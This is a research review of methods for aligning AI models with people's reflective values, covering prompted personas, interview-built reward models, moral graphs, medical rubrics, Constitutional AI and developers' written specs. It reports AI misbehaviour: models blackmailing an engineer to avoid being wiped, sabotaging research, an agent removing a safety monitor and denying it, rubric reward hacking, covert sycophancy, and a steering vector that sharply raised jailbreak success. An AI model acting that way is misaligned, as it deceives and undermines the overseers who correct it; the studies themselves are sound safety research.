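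The models nearly always called reporting right, but they predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the culprit was close to them. When asked what they would do themselves, the models gave answers closer to what they had called right than to what they predicted of people. So they already gave something like the ideal answer without a special prompt, though no model actually had to report anybody. The researchers see this as a possible fault, because these answers leave out the loyalty that the models considered when predicting what people would do. Some people would still refuse, after long thought, to report a brother for shoving someone in a hallway, so "what is right" and "what people endorse on reflection" may have different answers here.

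Telling a model that it has a good character trait changes how it describes itself more reliably than how it behaves. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told 12 models that they were agreeable or had strong self-control. The models' scores for these traits on personality questionnaires rose sharply. But models told they were agreeable were not consistently more likely to change their answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed, as agreeable people tend to be. Models told they had strong self-control took about as many risks as before in a card game where each further card could bring a loss. The newest of these models date from early to mid 2025, and the researchers left reasoning models for later work.

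Prompts seem to do more when they describe what to do. When Hu and colleagues gave models the role of a safety monitor, the share of attempted misuse that the models refused on one test rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so the rise doesn't prove better judgement. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), which compares ten ways of prompting for moral reasoning and safety, likewise found that varied examples and explicit mention of safety mattered, while small changes of wording hardly did. For moral advice to people, *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) found that no role was best in every situation. Its Socratic adviser scored well overall but was much stronger in some respects than in others.

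None of these experiments measured whether users would endorse the results on reflection, so how much of the gap a virtuous or expert role closes is unknown.

### Prompted values and trained values

A model can act on a value because a prompt asks for it or because of its training. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked inside models to see whether these work in the same way. They took 26,334 real requests and collected answers with no special prompt and with prompts asking the model to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten basic values, such as benevolence. For each value and each condition they calculated

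v = average activation when the answer shows the value − average activation when it does not

where activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Adding v to the activations should make the model express the value more, and it did. On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, the prompted version of v raised scores by 2.21 points on average and the version from unprompted answers raised them by 1.74.

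The two versions partly overlapped. After the researchers removed the overlap, the prompted version still raised scores by 1.62 points, but the unprompted one raised them by only 0.47. The part unique to the unprompted version mostly affected style. It led to more varied answers, which expressed achievement with words like "work" and "project", while answers from the prompted version kept repeating "achievement" and "goals".

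Prompting added a similar component for all ten values, and much of it was obedience. The researchers isolated the average difference between the two versions and added it to a Llama model whose prompt urged it to comply with harmful requests. This raised the success rate of the attacks from 13.3% to 97.2% on one test and from 23.8% to 90.4% on another. A model that is kind because its prompt asks for kindness therefore seems to rely partly on a general tendency to follow instructions, which a user can try to exploit for other purposes.

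That would help explain why models easily drop characters given to them in a prompt. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic one and one devoted to human flourishing. They put the statements in a prompt for some copies of three small models and trained other copies on them. They then told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. Prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while trained ones usually stayed in character. A language model also judged the trained versions more coherent than the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma. To test whether models stayed in character, the researchers used a program that identified which of the 11 characters an answer sounded like. Sarcasm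 is easier to recognise than honesty, so the test provides stronger evidence about the models' manner than about their conduct.

Prompts also helped produce training data. Maiya and colleagues gave the statements to a stronger model as a prompt and used its answers as the preferred ones in each preference pair. The small model, without the prompt, supplied the rejected ones. Hu and colleagues also turned roles into training data, but kept only the answers that the model judged better than its ordinary ones. They added a switch that falls back to the original model when a role wouldn't help, which preserved accuracy on factual questions. A developer can thus use a prompt as a first draft of behaviour that training later makes more durable, since a prompt is easy to write, read and change.

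Training does not make a vague instruction any clearer. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) trained a model to criticise and revise its answers using only lines such as "Be virtuous" and "Do what a virtuous person would do". These lines don't specify what virtue requires, so the revisions depended on the idea of virtue the model had picked up in earlier training.

A prompt also can't bring out behaviour that a model has lost. Hu and colleagues tested two models that had received further training on worked solutions to reasoning problems, with no examples of refusing harmful requests. That training had removed the refusal behaviour they had learned earlier. The models refused none of the harmful requests in any role, including the safety-monitor role.

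## Reward models built from what people say they value

People wrote only about 40 words on average when Ellis and Huang asked them to describe their preferences without help. Other researchers help people say more by interviewing them or having experts list what a good answer contains. They then use the results to score behaviour, so a developer can train a model against the scores instead of adding instructions to every prompt.

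### One person's idea of respect

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) introduces Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a method in which a chatbot interviews someone about a value and turns the transcript into a reward model. In the main study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched clips from a simple computer game in which four agents each own an orchard that fills a quarter of a six-by-six grid. The blue agent earns a reward for picking apples but nothing for picking up garbage, and it can wander into its neighbours' orchards. Participants had to teach the system when the blue agent was being respectful.

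1. The program sorts more than 1,000 clips into groups of similar ones and picks the most typical clip from each group, so that the person sees varied behaviour.
2. The person writes one to three sentences about each clip, saying whether the blue agent is respectful and why.
3. A language model guesses what the person is judging by, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It also suggests other things to consider, such as whether the agent steals apples or helps to pick up garbage.
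4. The person says whether the guess is right and whether the suggestions matter. Anyone who has changed their mind can explain the first clips again.
5. The program finds the clip it is least sure about and asks the person to explain that one too.

The finished reward model is a language model that reads the whole transcript and a text version of a new clip, then answers "respectful" or "disrespectful". The program measures its uncertainty about a clip as

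U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

If the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, U is 0.02, and asking about the clip would teach the program little. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, U is 0.9, and the question is worth asking. The program can keep asking until U is low for every clip, but the experiment allowed only one round of questions, and each reward model learned from four clips.

Participants then labelled 50 more clips, and the researchers tested the models on 20 of them. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on clips the person called respectful and its accuracy on clips the person called disrespectful. Guessing scores about 50%. In a smaller study, nine people decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve when either choice would kill someone. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson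 and Law, 2025) reports on the same 30 people who labelled the clips.

| Reward model | Respect | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Same network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Reflection improved accuracy in both studies, although the result for the car dilemmas is borderline (p = .05). According to the 2024 paper, the version without reflection used only what people had written before they reflected. It therefore had less information, and anyone who changed their mind during the dialogue then labeled the test clips by a definition it had not been given. This makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from better thinking and how much from more recent information.

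The dialogue also takes longer than labelling. In the respect study it averaged 16 minutes, while labelling 30 clips would take about eight minutes at the participants' usual speed. The extra time was worthwhile there, but in the car dilemmas about seven minutes of labelling would have produced a much better model than 18 minutes of dialogue. The networks had an advantage in those dilemmas because they were given a list of the relevant facts. When they had to work from images instead, the individual models scored 67%, about the same as the dialogue.

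Participants disagreed widely about what respect meant. Between them, they used 12 features to judge it. One person cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three people used seven features each. Some thought it was respectful to enter a neighbour's orchard if the neighbour had done it first. Only one pair of participants used exactly the same features. On average, two people shared 36% of the features that either of them used, compared with 46% in the car dilemmas.

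This explains why the network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing, even with 630 of them. A single reward model for "respect" would have suited hardly anyone in the study. People might agree more about a familiar setting, such as a shared kitchen, since few have settled opinions about squares on a grid. The researchers didn't train the blue agent with any of these reward models, so nobody knows whether participants would have liked how it behaved.

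### Which of two values is wiser

A model that serves many people can't follow everyone's definition at once. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose combining people's values by asking which ones are wiser. They define a value as something a person attends to when choosing, beyond practical concerns. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second check reflects a value.

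They tried this with 500 people, who matched the US population in age, sex and politics. Each participant considered how a chatbot should answer one of three messages. One came from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion, one from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and one asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed the participant about what they would pay attention to in answering. If someone offered only a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made or people they admired.

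The interview produced a "values card", which has a title and a short list of things to attend to. One of the researchers' example cards, "Honest Exchange", includes precise wording and openings for the other person to share what they know. Another, "Embodied Authenticity", includes bodily sensations that show whether the speaker fully endorses what they are saying. A survey would probably record both as "honesty". The process produced a card for 97% of participants, including people who started from a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

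One value counts as wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the old one or balance it against something else. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and each participant read three and said whether the person in each had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, called a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. One arrow runs from giving users a bullet-point list of viewpoints to helping them put their own understanding into words.

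The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. A common version of its formula is

score(v) = 0.15 + 0.85 · Σ score(u) / L(u)

where the sum covers every value u with an arrow to v, and L(u) is the number of arrows leaving u. Suppose values A, B and C each have a single arrow, to D, and D has a single arrow, to E. A, B and C each score 0.15, D scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.45 = 0.53, and E scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.53 = 0.60. A count of direct votes would put D first by three to one. PageRank puts E first, because people judged it wiser than the value that had beaten all the others.

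The method can favour a minority with relevant experience. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This one example doesn't prove that the method usually favours experience.

About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process. When the researchers showed people their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% agreed that theirs was placed fairly. About 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants.

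The weak point is the stories, which GPT-4 wrote to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants did not see a matching story in which someone moved the other way. In the experiments on Savage's rule, people changed their choices to fit whichever argument they had read. The moral graph is almost free of contradictions (it has only one small loop), but this might partly be because GPT-4's stories tended to run in the same direction. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people and that the study did not measure how much. A researcher could show half the participants each story in reverse and count how many of the graph's arrows reversed.

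The three researchers also left training a model to future work. They suggest that for each message a program could look up the highest-ranked value for that context, and people or another model could then rate answers by how well they follow that value's card. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal written while the paper was in progress, Klingefjord planned to train a model on artificial data and test it with paid workers, but the project's final report contains no results. The closest thing to a follow-up is *WiseLLama-8B*, released in 2024 by the Meaning Alignment Institute, which all three researchers gave as their affiliation. The institute trained it on conversations about values written by a language model, not on the judgements of the 500 Americans, and did not publish a paper about it. We therefore still don't know whether people would prefer a model trained on a moral graph.

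### Doctors scored against doctors' standards

In medicine, experts have written down what they value in far more detail. In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to create. Doctors wrote a rubric for each conversation, which gives points for things a good answer should include and deducts them for mistakes. GPT-4.1 marks the answers, and its marks match doctors' marks about as often as doctors' marks match each other. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, answers that doctors wrote without AI scored lowest. Doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, but the unedited answers of models from April 2025 scored higher than the doctors' answers.

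A harder version, HealthBench Professional, followed in 2026 with 525 cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores out of 100:

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Doctors, with unlimited time and access to the web | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |

If the rubrics are the profession's stated ideal and the doctors' answers are its conduct, the gap between them is 56.3 points. ChatGPT for Clinicians closed 15.3 of those points, or 27%. OpenAI designed the test and built the winning system. It also made the test difficult on purpose, giving extra weight to the hardest conversations, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary questions.

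Doctors don't normally write chatbot-style answers to patients or colleagues. In a consultation they can ask another question or look at a rash, and a doctor who would mention a side effect in person might leave it out of a written reply. The test therefore measures how well doctors write these answers, which may differ from how well they treat patients.

Long answers also have an advantage, because they can cover more of the rubric. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers on another medical test, and their scores rose with length. HealthBench Professional corrects for this by deducting about 2.9 points for each extra 1,000 characters, according to the rate given in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). On the hardest part of the original HealthBench, the report's own medical model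 fell behind GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 once the scores were corrected for length. Its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6-sol.

Length probably doesn't explain the whole lead over doctors. At the same rate, a 15.3-point lead would take about 5,200 extra characters, but GPT-5.6-sol's answers on HealthBench Professional average only 3,100 in total. Clinicians also rated an AI's answers above other clinicians' in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, a study that OpenAI did not run. Without knowing who had written the answers, they gave the AI's 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians' 3.58.

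A system can outscore doctors on a rubric without the doctors endorsing everything on it. Adding a criterion takes its writer almost no effort, but each one lengthens the answer the patient has to read. A doctor who saw the rubric after answering might regret leaving out a warning about kidney disease but still see no need for a paragraph on diet. OpenAI could measure reflective endorsement more directly by showing doctors the points they had missed and asking which they wished they had included.

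### Rubrics as training rewards

A rubric can also train a model. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, scored each answer by

reward = Σ w_j · c_j / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall had a weight of 0.9.

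Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever, and the rubric has four criteria: asking the child's age (essential), listing danger signs (important), suggesting ways to keep the child comfortable (optional) and not recommending aspirin (pitfall). An answer that asks the age and avoids aspirin but does nothing else scores 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66. An answer that never asks the age but meets the other three criteria gets the same score. Fixed weights can produce such ties by accident. Gunjal and colleagues got better results overall when the judging model used the whole rubric to give a single rating from 1 to 10.

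The researchers used about 3,500 HealthBench conversations to train a small Qwen model in several ways, then tested it on 1,000 others. During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and another model scored them.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| A judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
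| Rubrics by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Training on what experts value worked much better than copying what they wrote. If a perfect score counts as full endorsement, rubrics written by people closed 18% of the gap between copying and full endorsement. But a judge that compared each answer with a reference answer, without a rubric, produced 11.3 of the 14.4 points of improvement. The test may also overstate the benefit of the rubric methods, since it uses rubrics too.

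Rubrics can also be combined with other rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study that used rubrics for open-ended questions and automatic checks for questions with a definite answer. Using both worked better than using either alone.

### Gaming a rubric

Models learn to earn points in ways a rubric's writers didn't intend. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics and had strong language models compare its answers with those of the original model. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%.

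The judges had applied the rubric correctly, so better marking would not have solved the problem. The trained model met more of the listed criteria but neglected qualities the rubric left out, such as precision, relevance and brevity. The result weakens the comparison between doctors and machines, because a doctor's short answer could score poorly on a rubric and still be better. It doesn't show what doctors would have preferred, since the judges without a rubric were also language models.

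The judge can be at fault too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats its score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias might favour answers that are long, flattering or claim to be correct. Gaming occurs when training raises the part of the score that comes from bias while true quality stays the same or falls. Nobody can observe true quality, so *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses the scores of a stronger judge from a different model family as a substitute, and compares them with the training judge's scores every 20 training steps. If one judge were only harsher than the other, that would not make one score rise while the other falls, so when this happens the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge's bias.

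*Rubric Dropout* tries to prevent this by leaving out a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that the model doesn't keep training on the same rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in the rubric before training starts. That seems the more direct remedy when a rubric omits something important, since dropping criteria can't add a missing one.

### Finding a value or making one

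Blair and colleagues renamed the step in which people reconsider their definition between their two papers. In 2024, they called it the "preference clarification loop", which suggests that the preference already existed. In 2025, they called it the "preference construction loop". The later paper draws on psychologists including Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic, who argue that people often form their preferences about unfamiliar things only when someone asks.

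The interviews include examples of both. Some participants said the system's suggestions had made them consider aspects of respect they hadn't thought of, while others said the suggestions had helped them narrow their definition. At least one wasn't persuaded. In the car dilemmas, only one of nine people went back to re-explain the first examples, and another said their rules had stayed the same throughout. These people may have arrived with fairly settled views that the dialogue only helped them express.

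We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the system more often found definitions people already held or gave them new ones. People labelled the test clips soon after the dialogue, so the system would have predicted their labels equally well in either case. People's own impressions don't settle the question either. *OpenAI x DFT* reports that 71% of participants in the moral graph study said the process had clarified their thinking, but someone who had just adopted a new idea might say the same.

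An experiment could test how much the dialogue shapes the values people report. Researchers could randomly divide people into two groups, suggest to one that garbage matters and to the other that time spent in a neighbour's orchard matters, and have both label the same clips a week later. If the two groups' labels were alike, the suggestions had mostly helped people find views they already held. If each group still followed its suggestion, the dialogue had supplied part of the value.

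A person can endorse a value they formed only when asked. The news reader might not realise that she wants enough gossip to talk about with her sister until someone asks why she reads it. But in these studies a language model supplied the material people reflected on, by suggesting features of respect or writing the stories about wisdom. If the same model did this for millions of people, their definitions could drift towards its suggestions, and a developer who trained on their answers would mistake the model's influence for their values. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing the invented stories with real accounts of how users changed their minds, which would at least let people learn from each other's experience.

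## Written principles as the training target for a whole model

A rubric covers one kind of request, and an interview covers one person's idea of one value. A company that sells a general chatbot needs broader guidance, because the same person may ask it about taxes and a dying parent. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore each use a document in training, Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, that describes how they want a model to behave in every setting.

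### A model that corrects its own drafts

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Until then, the company had paid people to judge which of two answers was less harmful. The researchers instead used a language model with a short list of principles to make these judgments, though people still judged which answers were more helpful.

1. A model trained only to be helpful receives a request that invites a harmful answer. Suppose a woman asks how to read her husband's messages without his knowledge, and the draft recommends a spying app.
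2. The model reads a randomly chosen principle, such as an instruction to point out anything harmful or illegal, and criticises its own draft.
3. It rewrites the draft to deal with the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with other principles.
4. The developer trains a fresh model on the requests and the rewritten answers, leaving out the first drafts and the criticisms.
5. The new model writes two answers to each of many further requests, and a judging model estimates which one fits a principle better.
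6. Those estimates train a reward model, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

The judge's doubts survive into the reward model. If the judge gives the first answer a probability of 0.8, training minimises

−0.8 · log p − 0.2 · log(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the first answer. The minimum is at p = 0.8, so a close call stays a close call. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its estimates came out near 0 or 1, and models trained on them gave extreme answers. The researchers fixed this by squeezing those estimates into the range from 0.4 to 0.6.

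Human raters found the resulting models less harmful than similarly helpful models trained with ordinary RLHF. The new models were also less evasive and tended to explain why they objected to a request. Writing out a criticism before rewriting helped small models but made no noticeable difference to large ones.

A written principle is a normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, that anyone can read and dispute, which is harder to do with thousands of ratings. But the model still has to interpret it. For example, a principle against harm doesn't settle whether a mother may look at her teenage son's phone.

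### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

*Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes Claude's January 2026 constitution as a move away from a simple list of principles. The constitution is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised training and reinforcement learning (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, *Scaling Laws*). Most of it gives reasons and priorities instead of rules. *Claude’s Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) defines good values as "genuine care and ethical motivation combined with the practical wisdom" to apply them in real situations.

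Anthropic wants Claude to look for the goal behind a person's immediate request. It doesn't want Claude to serve people's "short-term impulses" at the expense of their long-term interests, and it considers someone too reliant on Claude if they wouldn't endorse that reliance on reflection.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI addresses the gap between what people request and what they would want on reflection. A model fails people where they most need it if it "optimizes for immediate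 approval", and risks paternalism if it "privately decides" what someone really wants. OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise that possibility, but it should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made.

When the man wants help texting his former girlfriend at one in the morning, GPT could, under OpenAI's guidance, remind him of what he said at breakfast and ask whether he is sure. If he is, he can send the text. The training target is therefore to give people a chance to reflect while leaving the choice to them. A recommender that replaces a scandal story with a finance tip without telling the user gives them no such chance.

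Mowshowitz thinks the Spec sets rules for action while the constitution emphasizes character, and that the update widened this difference. The update cut back guidance on curiosity and loving humanity, which OpenAI had classed as style but Mowshowitz considers far more important. Mowshowitz's complaint about the new examples matters more for training. Many of them have answers that several considerations support at once, so they don't show what GPT should do when two of the five values conflict.

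Publishing a document doesn't make a model follow it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new ways to teach the values. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Good behaviour with and without the reasons

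*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of training a model to behave as the document describes. In the main tests, a model is in charge of tasks at a fictional organisation and is tempted to do something wrong. In one, it learns from emails that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him to stop the wipe. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing 22% of the time on average.

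As a first remedy, the researchers generated thousands of similar temptations, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to copy them. They then generated new answers to the same kind of temptation with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example telling the model to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception. They removed the instruction before training, much as in context distillation. The model behaves well in both sets of transcripts, but in the second it more often discusses why.

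| Training data | Amount, in millions of tokens | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
| Good behaviour with better reasons | 30 | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

Copying good behaviour reduced the rate by about a third, and adding the reasons reduced it by 86% with the same amount of text. The researchers also tried selecting transcripts by their scores from the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF at the time. This worked even worse than selecting by behaviour alone, apparently because the preference model could not clearly distinguish good behaviour from bad in such a situation.

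The last row is the most surprising. In it, a user rather than the model could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks the model for advice. The researchers gave Claude one part of the constitution at a time and had it invent a suitable problem, improve the problem's wording and write a first answer. Claude then reread the whole exchange alongside that part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. Without this rewrite, the trained model did the wrong thing 19% of the time. With the rewrite but without the improvement to the problem's wording, it did so 2% of the time, which is within the margin of error. Nearly all the benefit thus came from the rewrite, which resembles the central step of Constitutional AI, in which a model compares a draft with a written ideal and corrects it.

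Training on advice also carried over better to situations unlike the test. Kutasov and colleagues ran an automated audit, in which other models probe for many kinds of misbehaviour, and the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Training on close copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in audits of this kind. Anthropic had used such copies to train Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both of which it released. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. A developer who trains on the test can therefore stop it from revealing misbehaviour without preventing much of that misbehaviour elsewhere.

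### Documents and stories about AI

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude misbehaved where its safety training had left gaps. Most of that training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the tests gave the model tools and a job to do. They reasoned that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned from the web about how AIs behave in dramatic stories, and in much science fiction the AI turns on its makers. One result that supports this is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

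They therefore tried to change those expectations. Before teaching a model to chat, they trained it further on text written by language models in the style of ordinary web pages and fiction. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution. Others were stories about an AI that acts as the constitution recommends, with narration that explains its decisions. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. (The baseline is higher than in the table because these models started without Claude's usual alignment training.)

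About 12,000 of the stories showed the AI with good "mental health", setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding them to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although none of the stories centred on blackmail and many described ordinary conversations. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered, or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked as well.

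The form of the text also mattered. The researchers turned each document into a user's question and an answer with the same information, and trained separate models on these chats. The models trained on documents did better on factual questions about the constitution, but only slightly better on open-ended ones. One explanation they offer is that a model gets most of its knowledge from documents and learns from chats how to use it. If a chat contains facts that are new to the model, it may learn that assistants make things up.

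Reinforcement learning could have undone all this, since it rewards a model for results. To check, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of which had read the constitution documents, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The improvement from the documents persisted after this training. In another experiment, they added descriptions of irrelevant tools and more varied instructions to requests for harmful help. This made behaviour on the temptation tests improve slightly faster, which suggests that variety helps even when it has little to do with the temptation.

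In *Alignment pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues intervened earlier, changing the text a model is trained on from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (small by current standards) on different mixtures of writing about AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models' choices worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced a measure of misalignment from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Because the researchers controlled all the text the models were trained on, they provide stronger evidence that text about AI affects an AI's behaviour than experiments on a finished Claude model do.

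Neither study shows that the lesson holds everywhere. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized Claude models, and Anthropic wrote the ideal, the training text and the tests. The researchers don't expect the method to stop a model from cheating if its training rewards cheating. They also can't rule out that Claude would do something harmful on its own initiative in situations they didn't test. An effect on three temptations and an audit isn't enough to show that a model has acquired a character.

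### A gap inside the model

A model can recite an ideal without acting on it, like the news reader who praises serious reporting. Kutasov and colleagues worried that their models would only memorise the constitution. They found that models whose answers to open-ended questions were closer to its spirit also blackmailed less, so the text had affected more than recall. But the models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. This difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers take it as a sign that the model had not fully adopted the character it could describe.

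Publicly released models can also depart from their developers' documents. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the sycophantic GPT‑4o update, which OpenAI released while its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, tried to measure how far models depart from principles they profess. They asked a model about a general principle in ten different wordings, then put it in specific scenarios where it had to choose between two options. Their simplest measure is

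D = |P(principle in the scenarios) − P(principle in general)|

where P is the share of answers that follow the principle. If a model agrees in all ten wordings that language models should avoid gender stereotypes, but answers four scenarios out of ten with a stereotype, D is 0.4. Across 23 principles, the average was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of that may come from the questions. One general question asks whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and the matching scenario asks the model, as Peter, which of two women he likes. A model could answer the two differently without contradicting itself, because the general question asks for a claim about people while the scenario asks for a choice made in character. In another scenario, a nurse walks into a room and the model must use "she" or "he". Either word is a reasonable guess, and only a pattern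 over many occupations would reveal a stereotype.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They argue that a choice reveals a preference only if whoever makes it has to live with the consequences. Gu and colleagues told a model that it controlled a car about to hit five pedestrians, but the model had no reason to think that anyone was in the road. By this standard, Gu and colleagues' experiment compared general stated preferences with detailed ones.

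Wang, Lobanova and colleagues ran experiments in which 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model saw two Quora-style questions, picked one and then had to answer it. All 20 models strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking, which the researchers call covert sycophancy. The effect was −310 points on the Elo rating scale used in chess, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time.

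Both companies want honest models that don't flatter people, so this looks like a gap between the written ideal and the models' conduct, though a limited one. The models avoided an awkward question when they had an alternative, which is different from lying in reply to one. An ordinary user doesn't offer a choice of questions, and the experiment tested which questions models pick, not how honestly they answer. The preference could still matter for an agent that decides which of a company's problems to work on first.

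Wang, Lobanova and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that different models professed nearly identical values, much more alike than people's, but often behaved in ways that did not match those values. Such agreement may be better evidence of how companies train models to describe themselves than of what the models will do.

### Booking a bullfight

A travel agent's choices affect others besides the customer. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) gave ten models tools to search for and buy tickets, and requests that never mentioned animal welfare. In one, a user asks for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. The model finds seven options, including a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls and a flamenco show, and must book one without asking questions.

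The researchers wrote 13 such scenarios and varied the prices, ratings and order of the options. A model that picked at random would avoid harming animals 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, did so 64.7% of the time. The other nine did significantly worse than chance, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 19%.

The researchers then instructed the models to work for a travel company that prefers experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved. Every model avoided harm more often, with increases ranging from 17 to 77 percentage points and averaging 48. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%. All ten models could therefore recognize, at least some of the time, that the bullfight was harmful and the flamenco show was not, but they mostly did not act on this until the instructions included the company's values.

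Brazilek and colleagues did not ask these models what they thought of bullfights, so the results don't show that the models profess concern for animals and then act against it. In one earlier test the paper cites, leading models recognised statements biased against animals but rarely condemned them. Booking the bullfight may be consistent with those responses.

The chance level is also a poor standard. The researchers made the harmful option the closest match to the request, so a model that just did what the user asked would score below 65%. A human travel agent might also score below that, but no one has yet tested people on the same scenarios. The gain from the new instructions is ambiguous too, because a model that follows instructions well would improve whether or not it had any values of its own.

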